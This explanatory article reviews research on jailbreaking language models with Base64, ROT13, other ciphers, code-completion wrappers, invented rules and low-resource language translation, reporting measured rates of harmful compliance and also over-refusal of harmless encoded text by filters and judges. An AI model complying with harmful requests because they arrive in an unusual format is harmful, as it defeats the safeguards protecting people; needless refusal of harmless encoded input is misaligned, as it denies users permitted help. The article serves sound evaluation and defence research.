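# Testing whether AI safety training generalizes, using ciphers, rare languages and unusual formats

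## What does a request in a rare format test?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, mostly using examples in ordinary prose. To test how far this training generalizes, researchers take a request that a model refuses, rewrite it in an unusual form, such as a cipher or a language with little text online, and send it again. If the model now complies, its earlier refusal seems to have depended on the request's form as well as its content.

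Anyone with access to a chatbot can run such a test, but interpreting the result is harder because a model that doesn't refuse an encoded message may have failed to decode it.

### Pretraining, safety training and refusal

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training a language model. The developer runs a neural network over a huge collection of documents and adjusts it to get better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nobody specifies which skills the network should learn, so what it learns depends on what the documents contain. For example, it needs some French to predict the next line of a French recipe and some Python to predict the next line of a Python script.

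The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 model family, which gives a sense of the scale of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and mathematics. The developers kept only web documents that contain English text and removed pages with too many symbols or too few letters, so even this collection is narrower than the web. Other developers include more languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages.

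A network fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, harmful or harmless, and is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with good replies to imitate, then on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. They often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model's replies receive scores. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually with a short explanation, and to behave as its developer intends.

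This later training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's training after the base model at 45 billion tokens and its pretraining at 5.93 trillion, a ratio of about 1 to 130. Only part of the later training is about safety. Most of the 2.1 million examples in the imitation stage teach chat, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists one of the safety datasets as contributing 10,957 examples.

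Safety data are also less varied than pretraining data. Developers can collect existing text for pretraining, but someone has to write or generate each harmful request and a suitable reply. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety datasets as heavily centred on English. Adding other languages is difficult because native speakers are expensive to recruit, and a well-trained model asked to translate a harmful request is likely to refuse. So a model can easily learn to read many kinds of text in which it has seen few or no examples of refusal.

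### One harmless sentence in four formats

A rewriting is any change to how a request is written that keeps its meaning. Here is "What time is it?" in four formats that researchers commonly use:

| Format | The sentence |
|---|---|
| ROT13 | Jung gvzr vf vg? |
| Base64 | V2hhdCB0aW1lIGlzIGl0Pw== |
| Homoglyphs | Whаt timе is it? |
| Leetspeak | Wh47 71m3 15 17? |

ROT13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so W becomes J and h becomes u. The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying the cipher twice restores the original text. Spaces and punctuation don't change, so word lengths remain visible.

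Base64 is an encoding that software uses to send data through channels that carry only text. A computer stores each character of plain English as one byte, which is eight binary digits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, joins them into a string of 24 digits, cuts the string into four groups of six, and writes each group as one character from a set of 64. The first three letters of the sentence work out like this:

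- "Wha" in bytes: 01010111 01101000 01100001
- the same digits in sixes: 010101 110110 100001 100001
- as numbers: 21, 54, 33, 33
- as Base64 characters: V, 2, h, h

The whole sentence has 16 bytes, which make five groups of three with one byte left over. Two equals signs pad the last group, and the result has 24 characters. No character in the result stands for a single letter of the original, and the same letter is encoded differently depending on its position in its group of three. This makes Base64 harder to learn by simple substitution than ROT13, although the web contains much more Base64.

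A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. In the third row of the table, the "a" in "What" and the "e" in "time" are Cyrillic letters. A reader sees nothing odd, but the Latin "a" has the code U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" has U+0430. A program that searches the line for "What" therefore finds no match, and a language model receives different tokens.

Leetspeak, a style of spelling from the bulletin boards of the 1980s, replaces letters with digits or symbols of a similar shape. The version here uses 4 for a, 7 for t, 1 for i, 3 for e and 5 for s, but there is no fixed table, and another common version uses @ for a and ! for i. Unlike ROT13 and Base64, which a mechanical rule decodes exactly, leetspeak can lose information. Out of context, "15 17" could be "is it" or a pair of numbers.

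### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why such rewritings affect refusal. It studies jailbreaks, which are altered prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and proposes that safety training fails in two ways.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of safety failures competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For instance, a user might impose a rule on the wording of the reply that any ordinary refusal would break. The model then cannot both obey the rule and refuse in its usual way, and sometimes it obeys. The request itself may be in plain English.

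Mismatched generalization is the failure that rare formats are meant to expose. A model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not reach, so it responds competently and without the caution it would show elsewhere. Base64 was the authors' sharpest example. They supposed that large models pick it up during pretraining and learn to follow instructions in it, while safety training contains nothing so unnatural. (They misdescribe the encoding, as one that turns each byte into three characters. That would make the sentence above 48 characters long. The slip has no bearing on their experiments, which used real Base64.)

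In the spring of 2023 the researchers tested three models, all long since superseded: OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of attempts to get harmful output from its models. For a second set, they had GPT-4 generate 500 candidates. They removed near-duplicates, which left 338, and then discarded any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data. They used it only for the three strongest of their 30 jailbreak methods, so the results for plain Base64 rest on the 32 requests alone.

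The researchers labelled every reply by hand. "Good Bot" meant that the model refused, "Bad Bot" that it gave a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, and "Unclear" covered the rest, including replies in which the model misread the prompt. The labels don't measure whether a harmful answer was accurate or useful.

The Base64 test came in several versions, which separate the encoding of the request from the encoding of the reply. These are the shares of harmful answers:

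| Request | Reply asked for | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No special form | 3% | 0% |
| Plain | Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Base64, with a note saying so | No special form | 9% | 0% |
| Base64, with no other text | No special form | 16% | 3% |
| Base64, with a note saying so | Base64 | 34% | 38% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, and that doing both is by far the most effective. Their results support the second claim. With both encoded, GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers out of 32 and Claude v1.3 gave 12, compared with one and none for the plain requests. The evidence for the first claim is much weaker. GPT-4 gave three harmful answers when only the request was encoded, or five when the encoded request came without a note, compared with two when only the reply was encoded. For Claude v1.3, the order is reversed or tied.

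The fairest test of whether a model refuses the same request in a different form compares the plain request with the bare Base64 string. In the well-known Base64 result, that change took GPT-4 from one harmful answer to five and Claude from none to one. With only 32 requests, differences of that size are weak evidence. Most of the effect appeared only when the model also had to write its reply in Base64, which changes the task. The paper reporting the result treats the extra effect as a sign that the opening of a model's reply influences whether a refusal follows. The model may hardly ever have seen a refusal written in Base64. That would still be mismatched generalization, but in the model's writing at least as much as in its reading.

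GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, gave a harmful answer to only one of the 32 requests in the full Base64 version, but this did not mean it was safer. The authors labelled 91% of its replies unclear, and it could not answer a harmless question in the same format. The stronger models were vulnerable to these requests because they could read Base64.

Thin coverage in the safety data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because developers presumably wrote few ordinary instructions in Base64 either, and GPT-4 still followed instructions in Base64. Two papers suggest why instruction-following might generalize further than refusal, though neither is about encodings. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in office work by a language-model agent. They matched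 both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but carried the safe teacher's behaviour over to new tasks much less well. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests that training may change which of several existing policies a model expresses without changing the policies themselves. A model could then have a cautious policy for prose and an incautious one for everything else. The paper's demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show that this can happen, but not whether it happened in GPT-4.

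Wei and colleagues concluded from their results that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. Their clearest example is a filter that runs on a smaller model. If the filter cannot decode Base64 but the main model can, the filter will pass messages that the main model acts on. They also argued that scale alone would not close the gap between safety and capability, because each new ability, such as reliably decoding ROT13, adds another kind of input that safety training has to cover.

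The warning against assuming that refusal will spread by itself has held up, but the prediction that the gap must persist in capable models has not, at least for languages. In 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues gave several open models translated variants of a standard set of harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% in translation for Olmo 3.1 32B, stayed below 1% for Qwen3.5 27B, and fell from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Mismatched generalization therefore needs to be measured in each model.

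### What the inference needs

The test is meant to work like a controlled experiment, changing a request's form while keeping its meaning the same. If the model refuses the original request but complies with the rewritten one, the difference must come from the form. The second inference is that safety training did not generalize to the new form, because the developer trained the model to refuse requests with this meaning and it refused only the original.

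If a model responds differently when a request is rewritten in a rare format, the difference can be attributed to the format only if the rewriting preserves the request's meaning and nothing else in the prompt changes. To attribute the difference to safety training failing to generalize, the model must also be able to read the format, and the format must have been absent from safety training. Each of these four conditions can fail, and some did in 2023.

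ROT13 and Base64 preserve a request's meaning exactly, but whether a translation does is a matter of judgement. Neuwinger and colleagues require a rewritten request to keep its harmful intent, so that complying would still be unsafe, and to read naturally, since otherwise the test measures the quality of the translation. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked their prompts and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, so a model that answers one of the remaining 9% may have done nothing wrong. Even an exact encoding adds a cue that the plain request lacks. People seldom encode innocent questions, so using Base64 may suggest that the sender has something to hide, and a model could refuse for that reason without considering the request itself.

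**The test assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes.** But an encoded request often comes with instructions that name the format and explain how to decode it and how to reply, and any of these can alter the model's behaviour. A wrapper condition controls for this by putting the same instructions around the request in its original form. In the table above, the plain request with a Base64 reply is roughly such a condition. It shows that asking for an encoded reply had little effect unless the request was also in Base64.

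**The model can read the format.** GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 32 requests in ROT13, the same number as for bare Base64 strings. In Base64, it refused 26 requests and gave one unclear reply. In ROT13, it refused seven and gave 20 unclear replies, so it gave harmful answers to five of the 12 requests that it either refused or answered on topic. One of the unclear ROT13 replies, to a question about where to buy unlicensed guns, lists websites for unlicensed fonts.

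Wei and colleagues checked comprehension with a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn", but they asked only this one question in each format, and both right and wrong answers to it were misleading. GPT-4 answered it correctly in ROT13, although most of its other replies in that format were unclear. Claude v1.3 gave on-topic harmful answers to 12 of the 32 requests in the full Base64 version, even though it got the unicorn question wrong there. A sound test has to check that the model understands each request, for example by asking it to restore the original text.

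A request in a rare format tests generalization only if the format was absent from safety training. The 2023 study called it "likely" that safety training contained no Base64, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their data, and the study acknowledged that its hypotheses could be confirmed only indirectly. The assumption was reasonable in early 2023, but it becomes less so each year that Base64 remains a well-known jailbreak, since a developer who has read the paper can add encoded requests to the training set. A current model that refuses a harmful request in Base64 may have generalized from prose or may have learned Base64 refusals directly, and its replies alone do not distinguish the two. With open training data, such as Olmo 3's, researchers can at least search for the format.

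## What happens to refusal under ciphers, code and invented formats?

Researchers also rewrite requests in artificial formats other than Base64. Sorting these formats by what they change is useful because some kinds are more likely than others to have appeared in a model's pretraining data, and some change the task as well as the text.

| What the format changes | Example, using "What time is it?" | Has the model probably met it in pretraining? |
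|---|---|---|
| Character codes | "What" in ASCII numbers: 87 104 97 116 | Yes, in web pages, emails and code |
| Letter substitution | Caesar cipher: Zkdw wlph lv lw? | Caesar and leetspeak yes, most others rarely |
| Look-alike characters | A Cyrillic "а" in "Whаt" | The characters yes, such mixtures less often |
| Pictures made of text | Large letters drawn with slashes and dashes | Yes, though models read them badly |
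| Program code | words = ["What", "time", "is", "it?"] | Yes for Python, much less for rare languages |
| Mathematical notation | Find t such that t = clock(now) | Yes, but seldom for everyday requests |
| Rules invented for the test | A letter table or language game explained in the prompt | Not the rule itself, though perhaps similar ones |

ASCII is the standard numbering of English characters on computers. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places. The table uses a shift of three, and ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so "What" becomes "Dszg".

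The last column is partly guesswork, since few developers publish their training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) counted shift ciphers in a web corpus by searching for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and checking the matches by hand. That measures how often people discuss a cipher, which may differ from how often they write in it. Model performance still fits the general pattern. Guo et al. found in *All Code, No Thought* that models reason better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) had models decode harmless text after one worked example per cipher. GPT-4o scored 0.96 out of 1 on the Caesar cipher but 0.39 on Atbash, which is no more complicated.

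Length seems to be an obstacle as well as rarity. All five models in that test failed on Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a group of five. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), Bacon's cipher makes a text 7.93 times as long in tokens, compared with 2.48 times for the Caesar cipher.

A request written as a half-finished program or a mathematics problem also gives the model a new task, and finishing that task may conflict with refusing. Maskey and colleagues accordingly classify a method that restates requests as mathematics as an example of competing objectives, alongside role-play and similar tricks. Results for code and mathematics are therefore harder to interpret as tests of mismatched generalization than results for an encoding that adds no task.

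### CipherChat and the condition with no cipher

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) extended the Base64 experiment to a range of encodings and ciphers with a method called CipherChat. They took 199 requests from each of 11 domains, such as crime, insults and privacy, in a Chinese safety benchmark, and also translated them into English. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each prompt contained instructions about the cipher and three enciphered example exchanges with unsafe replies. A program decoded the model's answers, and GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe.

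To check whether the models understood the ciphers, the researchers had people read 50 replies for each cipher and count those that were natural and relevant to the request as valid. GPT-4's English replies were valid 94% of the time in the Caesar cipher, 86% in Morse code and 100% in ASCII numbers. None of GPT-3.5's replies were valid in Caesar or Morse, and 48% were valid in ASCII.

Across the 11 domains, unsafe replies under the ASCII encoding averaged 72.1% for GPT-4 and 23.7% for GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the more powerful model was less safe. But these rates depend on a model's ability to use the encoding as well as its willingness to give unsafe replies. In the crimes domain, 37.2% of GPT-3.5's ASCII replies were unsafe, and only about 48% were valid. If all the unsafe replies were valid, roughly three quarters of its valid replies were unsafe, slightly more than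 GPT-4's 68.3%. By this rough estimate, GPT-3.5 was no more cautious than GPT-4 when it could give a valid reply.

One of the paper's own conditions poses a more serious problem for its conclusion. In this condition, which Yuan and colleagues called SelfCipher, the prompt mentioned a cipher, but the requests, examples and replies were all in ordinary language. They suggested that it might evoke a secret cipher inside the model. In effect, it is close to a wrapper condition. With SelfCipher, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time on the crimes domain in English, about as often as with real ciphers, so much of the headline effect may not come from the encoding.

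The experiments that removed parts of the prompt make it possible to say more. These are GPT-4's rates of unsafe replies in the same domain:

| Prompt | No cipher | ASCII | Caesar | Morse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and unsafe examples | 70.9% | 68.3% | 73.4% | 55.3% |
| Unsafe examples only | 1.0% | 57.8% | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| Instructions and harmless examples | 1.0% | 2.0% | 25.6% | 39.7% |

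With the full prompt, using a real cipher barely raised the rate of unsafe responses. Without the instructions, unsafe examples had little effect in plain English but a large effect in all three encodings. The bottom row comes closest to testing generalization, because its prompts don't demonstrate unsafe behaviour. There the Caesar cipher and Morse code still raised the rate far above the 1.0% for plain text, but ASCII did not, even though GPT-4 handled ASCII perfectly in the validity check. CipherChat therefore contains evidence of mismatched generalization, but the effect is smaller than the headline figures suggest and depends on the format.

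Not every model that could read a format became unsafe in it. Yuan and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave valid ASCII replies 96% of the time and no unsafe ones.

### Requests written as code

Developers train models on a lot of code, so the main concern here is whether a model still treats a request written in code as a request, more than whether it can read it. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) turned 520 harmful requests into code-completion tasks and gave them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They stored each request in the program as a complete sentence in a string, as separate words in order, or as separate words in reverse order. They expected safety training to generalize less well the further the input was from natural language.

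The average rate of harmful answers rose from 51% to 68% to 78% across the three versions, but it rose at each step for only three of the eight models. These were two versions of GPT-4, and Claude 2, which went from 24% to 36% to 84%. For the other five, the rate was lower with reversed words than with words in order. GPT-3.5's rate, for example, fell from 94% to 92% to 84%. Ren and colleagues noticed that weaker models often misread the reversed version and took the first word as the whole task. Distance from natural language therefore seems to be able to weaken comprehension as well as refusal. The paper ranks the three versions by how unlike ordinary text they look, without measuring that distance.

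The claim that the method succeeded at least 80% of the time against every model is based on the most successful of its three versions for each model. On average, even the mildest version had a large effect, but two GPT-4 models and Claude 2 refused most requests written in it.

Ren and colleagues also translated the programs from Python into C++ and Go, using 50 of the requests and four models. Claude 2 gave harmful answers 24% of the time in Python, 72% in C++ and 74% in Go. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher rate in Go to the smaller amount of Go in code datasets, which would make it a parallel to rare human languages. The C++ result doesn't fit this explanation, because they count C++ among the popular languages. One of the GPT-4 versions came closer to what they expected, with 12% in Python, 16% in C++ and 40% in Go. GPT-3.5 and the older Claude model were at 90% or above in all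 three.

Part of the effect came from how the program specified the reply. When the researchers described the desired output in a comment instead of building it into the code, the older Claude model's rate fell from 92% to 42%, even though the request was stored in the same way. Putting an ordinary piece of code in front of a plain-text request had no effect on GPT-4 or Claude 2. The effect depended on the task of completing the program, so competing objectives explain it at least as well as unfamiliar input does.

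Models have trouble using very rare programming languages at all, which limits these languages' use as a stronger test. In *EsoLang-Bench*, frontier models that scored 85–95% on standard coding tests scored 0–11% in esoteric languages, and adding examples to the prompt did not significantly improve their scores.

### Ten ciphers and the ability to decode them

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured decoding and refusal separately. To test decoding, the researchers built CipherBench, a set of 240 harmless sentences in ten formats, grouped as common, uncommon or novel. Five models decoded 35.95% of sentences in the common formats, which included Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak. They decoded 21.53% in the uncommon formats, such as shifting each letter one key along a keyboard, and 21.87% in the novel formats. Leetspeak was the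 easiest at 46.20%, and pictures made of text were the hardest at 3.80%.

Some formats in the "novel" group are not entirely new. People have long made text pictures on the internet. Another format, which replaces each letter with its coordinates in a five-by-five grid, is nearly the same as the Polybius square of ancient Greece, which *CipherBank* (2025) includes among its standard ciphers. Success on the "novel" group therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a new rule.

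Decoding success also depends heavily on guessing. When Handa and colleagues replaced the sentences with random characters under the same rules, the success rate fell by 78.82% on average. In CipherBank, models likewise did better on familiar material, such as lines from Shakespeare, than on less structured private data. This matters for refusal because a model can work out what a request is about from a few decoded words, even if it can't recover the exact text.

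For the safety test they used 50 harmful requests and added GPT-5 to the same five models. They added a sentence to each prompt to nudge the model towards answering, and ran a plain-text version with the same addition, which serves as a comparison. The percentages below are for requests decoded and replies judged unsafe:

| Format | GPT-4o decoded | GPT-4o unsafe | Llama 3.1 70B decoded | Llama 3.1 70B unsafe | GPT-5 decoded | GPT-5 unsafe |
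|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | 0 | – | 48 | – | 0 |
| Base64 | 100 | 10 | 78 | 44 | 66 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 98 | 24 | 0 | 28 | 80 | 0 |
| Letter grid | 42 | 36 | 2 | 8 | 76 | 0 |

GPT-4o shows the expected pattern: it refused every request in plain text and a smaller share in each encoding. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the added sentence alone produced unsafe replies to almost half the plain-text requests, and encoding the requests only lowered that rate. Without the plain-text result for comparison, its 44% rate under Base64 could be mistaken for an effect of the encoding.

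GPT-4o decoded Base64 best and was also safest in it. Handa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have added well-known encodings to safety training. That is plausible, but the difference between formats was much smaller on a second set of requests, where GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 51% in Base64 (up from 10% on the first set), 52% in ROT13 and 59% in the letter grid.

Some of the unsafe replies are also hard to explain. Llama decoded none of the ROT13 requests but gave unsafe replies to 28% of them. The researchers suggest that partial decoding was enough to produce unsafe replies. They also acknowledge that their judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, misclassified some replies. Both could have contributed to the 28% figure.

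To check for excessive caution, the researchers rewrote the 50 requests to keep the alarming words but ask for something safe, such as how to neutralize a poison. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had the worst result, and the judge flagged 40% of its replies in the letter grid. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the judge had mistaken the model's reminders to itself not to give harmful instructions for a problem in many of them, so the 40% partly reflects the judge's errors. GPT-5 handled the safe requests correctly.

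False alarms occur in deployed systems, where separate filters may act before the model does. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns users that harmless Base64 strings and other encoded data can trigger them. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a ROT13 message asking them to call the user Christopher. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did so, while a filter on Claude Opus 4.6 paused the chat. A test run through a public chatbot can therefore record a refusal that the model's safety training didn't cause. Such cases are rarely counted because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, studies of excessive refusal use ordinary text and studies of encodings use harmful requests.

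### Does greater ability widen the gap?

Yuan et al., Ren et al. and Handa et al. all argue that more capable models can be more vulnerable. This is almost certainly true at the lower end of ability, since a model cannot act on a request it cannot read. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests. Base64 cut harmful replies from 22.87% to 0.13% and raised comprehension failures from 0.27% to 65.60%. Leetspeak with added emojis cut harmful replies to 2.40%, again with many more comprehension failures. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that harmful replies averaged only 1.3% across five open models under Base64, ROT13 and vowel removal. The open models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using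 a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) couldn't decode ROT13 at all. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) observed that small models may simply treat an enciphered request as a puzzle to solve.

Once a model can read a format, it may refuse fewer harmful requests in that format than in ordinary text, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o did, but more capable models don't necessarily do this. Claude 2 is an early counterexample and GPT-5 a stronger one. GPT-5 decoded between 38% and 80% of the harmful requests in the eight single ciphers that required exact decoding, and gave no unsafe replies in any of them. With two ciphers combined, its highest rate of unsafe replies was 8% (four requests out of 50), compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Handa and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which models that decode better are more vulnerable. Their results support this when GPT-4o is compared with weaker models, but contradict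 it when GPT-5 is compared with GPT-4o.

Ren and colleagues made a seemingly more controlled comparison between Llama 2 70B and CodeLlama 70B, which is the same model with further training on code. When requests were stored as a string, CodeLlama gave harmful answers to 93% of them, compared with 40% for Llama 2. Further training can weaken refusal as well as improve coding, so coding ability may not be the cause. When the words were stored separately, the two models were almost level, at 93% and 90%.

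The same confound affects every comparison between generations of models. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in both safety training and ability, and it also reasons before answering, so it can decode the request into plain English and then judge it. Any of these differences could account for its refusals. A simple account that fits the evidence is that safety training determines whether a gap appears, but only in models whose ability makes one possible.

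The best models now have little trouble reading well-known formats. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that five frontier models broke 65–86% of the cryptographic schemes in a benchmark for which practical breaks were known. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that complex ciphers greatly reduce the performance of weaker models but affect stronger ones less.

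### Rules that the model has never seen

An invented rule is a good test because the developer cannot have included it in safety training. But the prompt has to teach the rule, which adds the kind of extra instructions that made CipherChat so hard to interpret.

Testing models with invented ciphers was hardly possible in 2023. Yuan and colleagues made up a cipher with a random letter table, but models could not use it even when given more than ten examples. They concluded that models could use only letter ciphers they had seen in pretraining. Handa and colleagues challenged this with a cipher that substitutes whole words, which Llama 3.1 8B decoded 90% of the time when the prompt included the word list. Word substitution is much easier, however, because the model still handles ordinary words and can look up each one.

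Later work on harmless tasks found that models could learn new rules to a limited extent. Six models in *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) did slightly but consistently better when a substitution followed a reversible rule than when it did not, which suggests that they partly worked out the rule from examples. But when *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French and asked it to work out the method, it recovered almost nothing and consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. Following a rule stated in the prompt is evidently much easier for models than discovering one.

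*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that current frontier models can learn an arbitrary cipher from the prompt and that refusal weakens under it. GPT-5's perfect record on single ciphers may therefore not extend to ciphers outside Handa and colleagues' list.

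## What happens to alignment in rare languages and unusual scripts?

Hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in Base64 except to test it, but Bengali has about 285 million native speakers. If a model stops refusing harmful requests in Bengali, this affects many people who weren't trying to bypass its safeguards. A request in Bengali also doesn't suggest that the sender has something to hide, whereas an encoded one may.

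A natural language tests generalization less cleanly than a cipher does. The amount of training text falls gradually from English to languages such as Igala, which about two million Nigerians speak, so no clear line separates the languages that safety training covered from the rest. Translation can also change a request, because the same words can have different connotations in different places. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western ways, a meaning that a word-for-word translation loses.

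### The 2023 results, repeated on newer models

Two papers from October 2023 drew attention to the problem. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into 12 languages. They reported that GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with 1% in English. The rates for the individual languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani.

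Even these four rates depend on both GPT-4's willingness to comply and its ability to understand the request. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 only named the language or translated the request. Among replies in which it either answered or refused, 86% were harmful in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani, which moves Hmong from third place to first.

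In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as high-resource (above 1%), medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) or low-resource (below 0.1%). GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. The older ChatGPT model's rate also roughly tripled from high-resource to low-resource languages.

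The two papers' results are more similar than they appear. Both tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Bengali, and both found a rate of about 13%. But Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues put it in their middle group and reserved the lowest for languages such as Hmong. Papers still define "low-resource" differently, so comparisons by tier are rough.

The gap that Deng and colleagues measured has since mostly closed for the best models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated their test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap was 2.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, although the paper's summary puts all of Google's frontier models within one point. The low-resource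 languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are far from the rarest. The prompts had also been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found a similar split between models. They sent six models 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard set, in ten languages. These are the percentages of unsafe replies in five of them:

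| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |

GPT-4o was both the scorer and one of the models tested. Native speakers checked 100 of its labels in each language except Swahili and agreed with them reasonably well.

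Atil and colleagues then added two jailbreak methods, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that surrounds it with text designed to prevent a refusal. They concluded that jailbreaks reverse the usual pattern and make high-resource languages more vulnerable, which is true of the small open models but not of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 under the second method. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 74% of the logic versions in English and 40% in Telugu, presumably because it could not follow the logic in Telugu. With the second method, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili. Both had looked almost equally safe in these languages when the requests were plain. The problem is not limited to rare languages, since Sonnet 4's rate in Chinese was 45%.

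The defences were just as uneven. Asking a model to check its own reply helped GPT-4o in nearly every case. The same check more than doubled Qwen2.5 7B's rate of unsafe replies to plain requests in English, but cut the rate in Swahili by 82%. A separate classifier trained on Qwen2.5 7B's replies reached F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of up to 0.87 and 0.89 on replies to the two jailbreaks, but at most 0.68 on other models' replies to plain requests.

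### Translation, mixed languages and changes of script

Full translation is only one way to move a request into another language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared four, shown here with Russian:

| Rewriting | What happens to the request | "What time is it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | All of it goes into the other language | Который час? |
| Code-switching | Only the key words do | What время is it? |
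| Transliteration | The translation is respelled in another script | Kotoryy chas? |
| Translationese | The translation goes back to English and out again | Который сейчас час? (for example) |

The researchers took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, wrote a harmless twin for each, and used Google Translate to produce versions in 18 languages. They arranged the languages in four tiers, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French at the top to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese at the bottom. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

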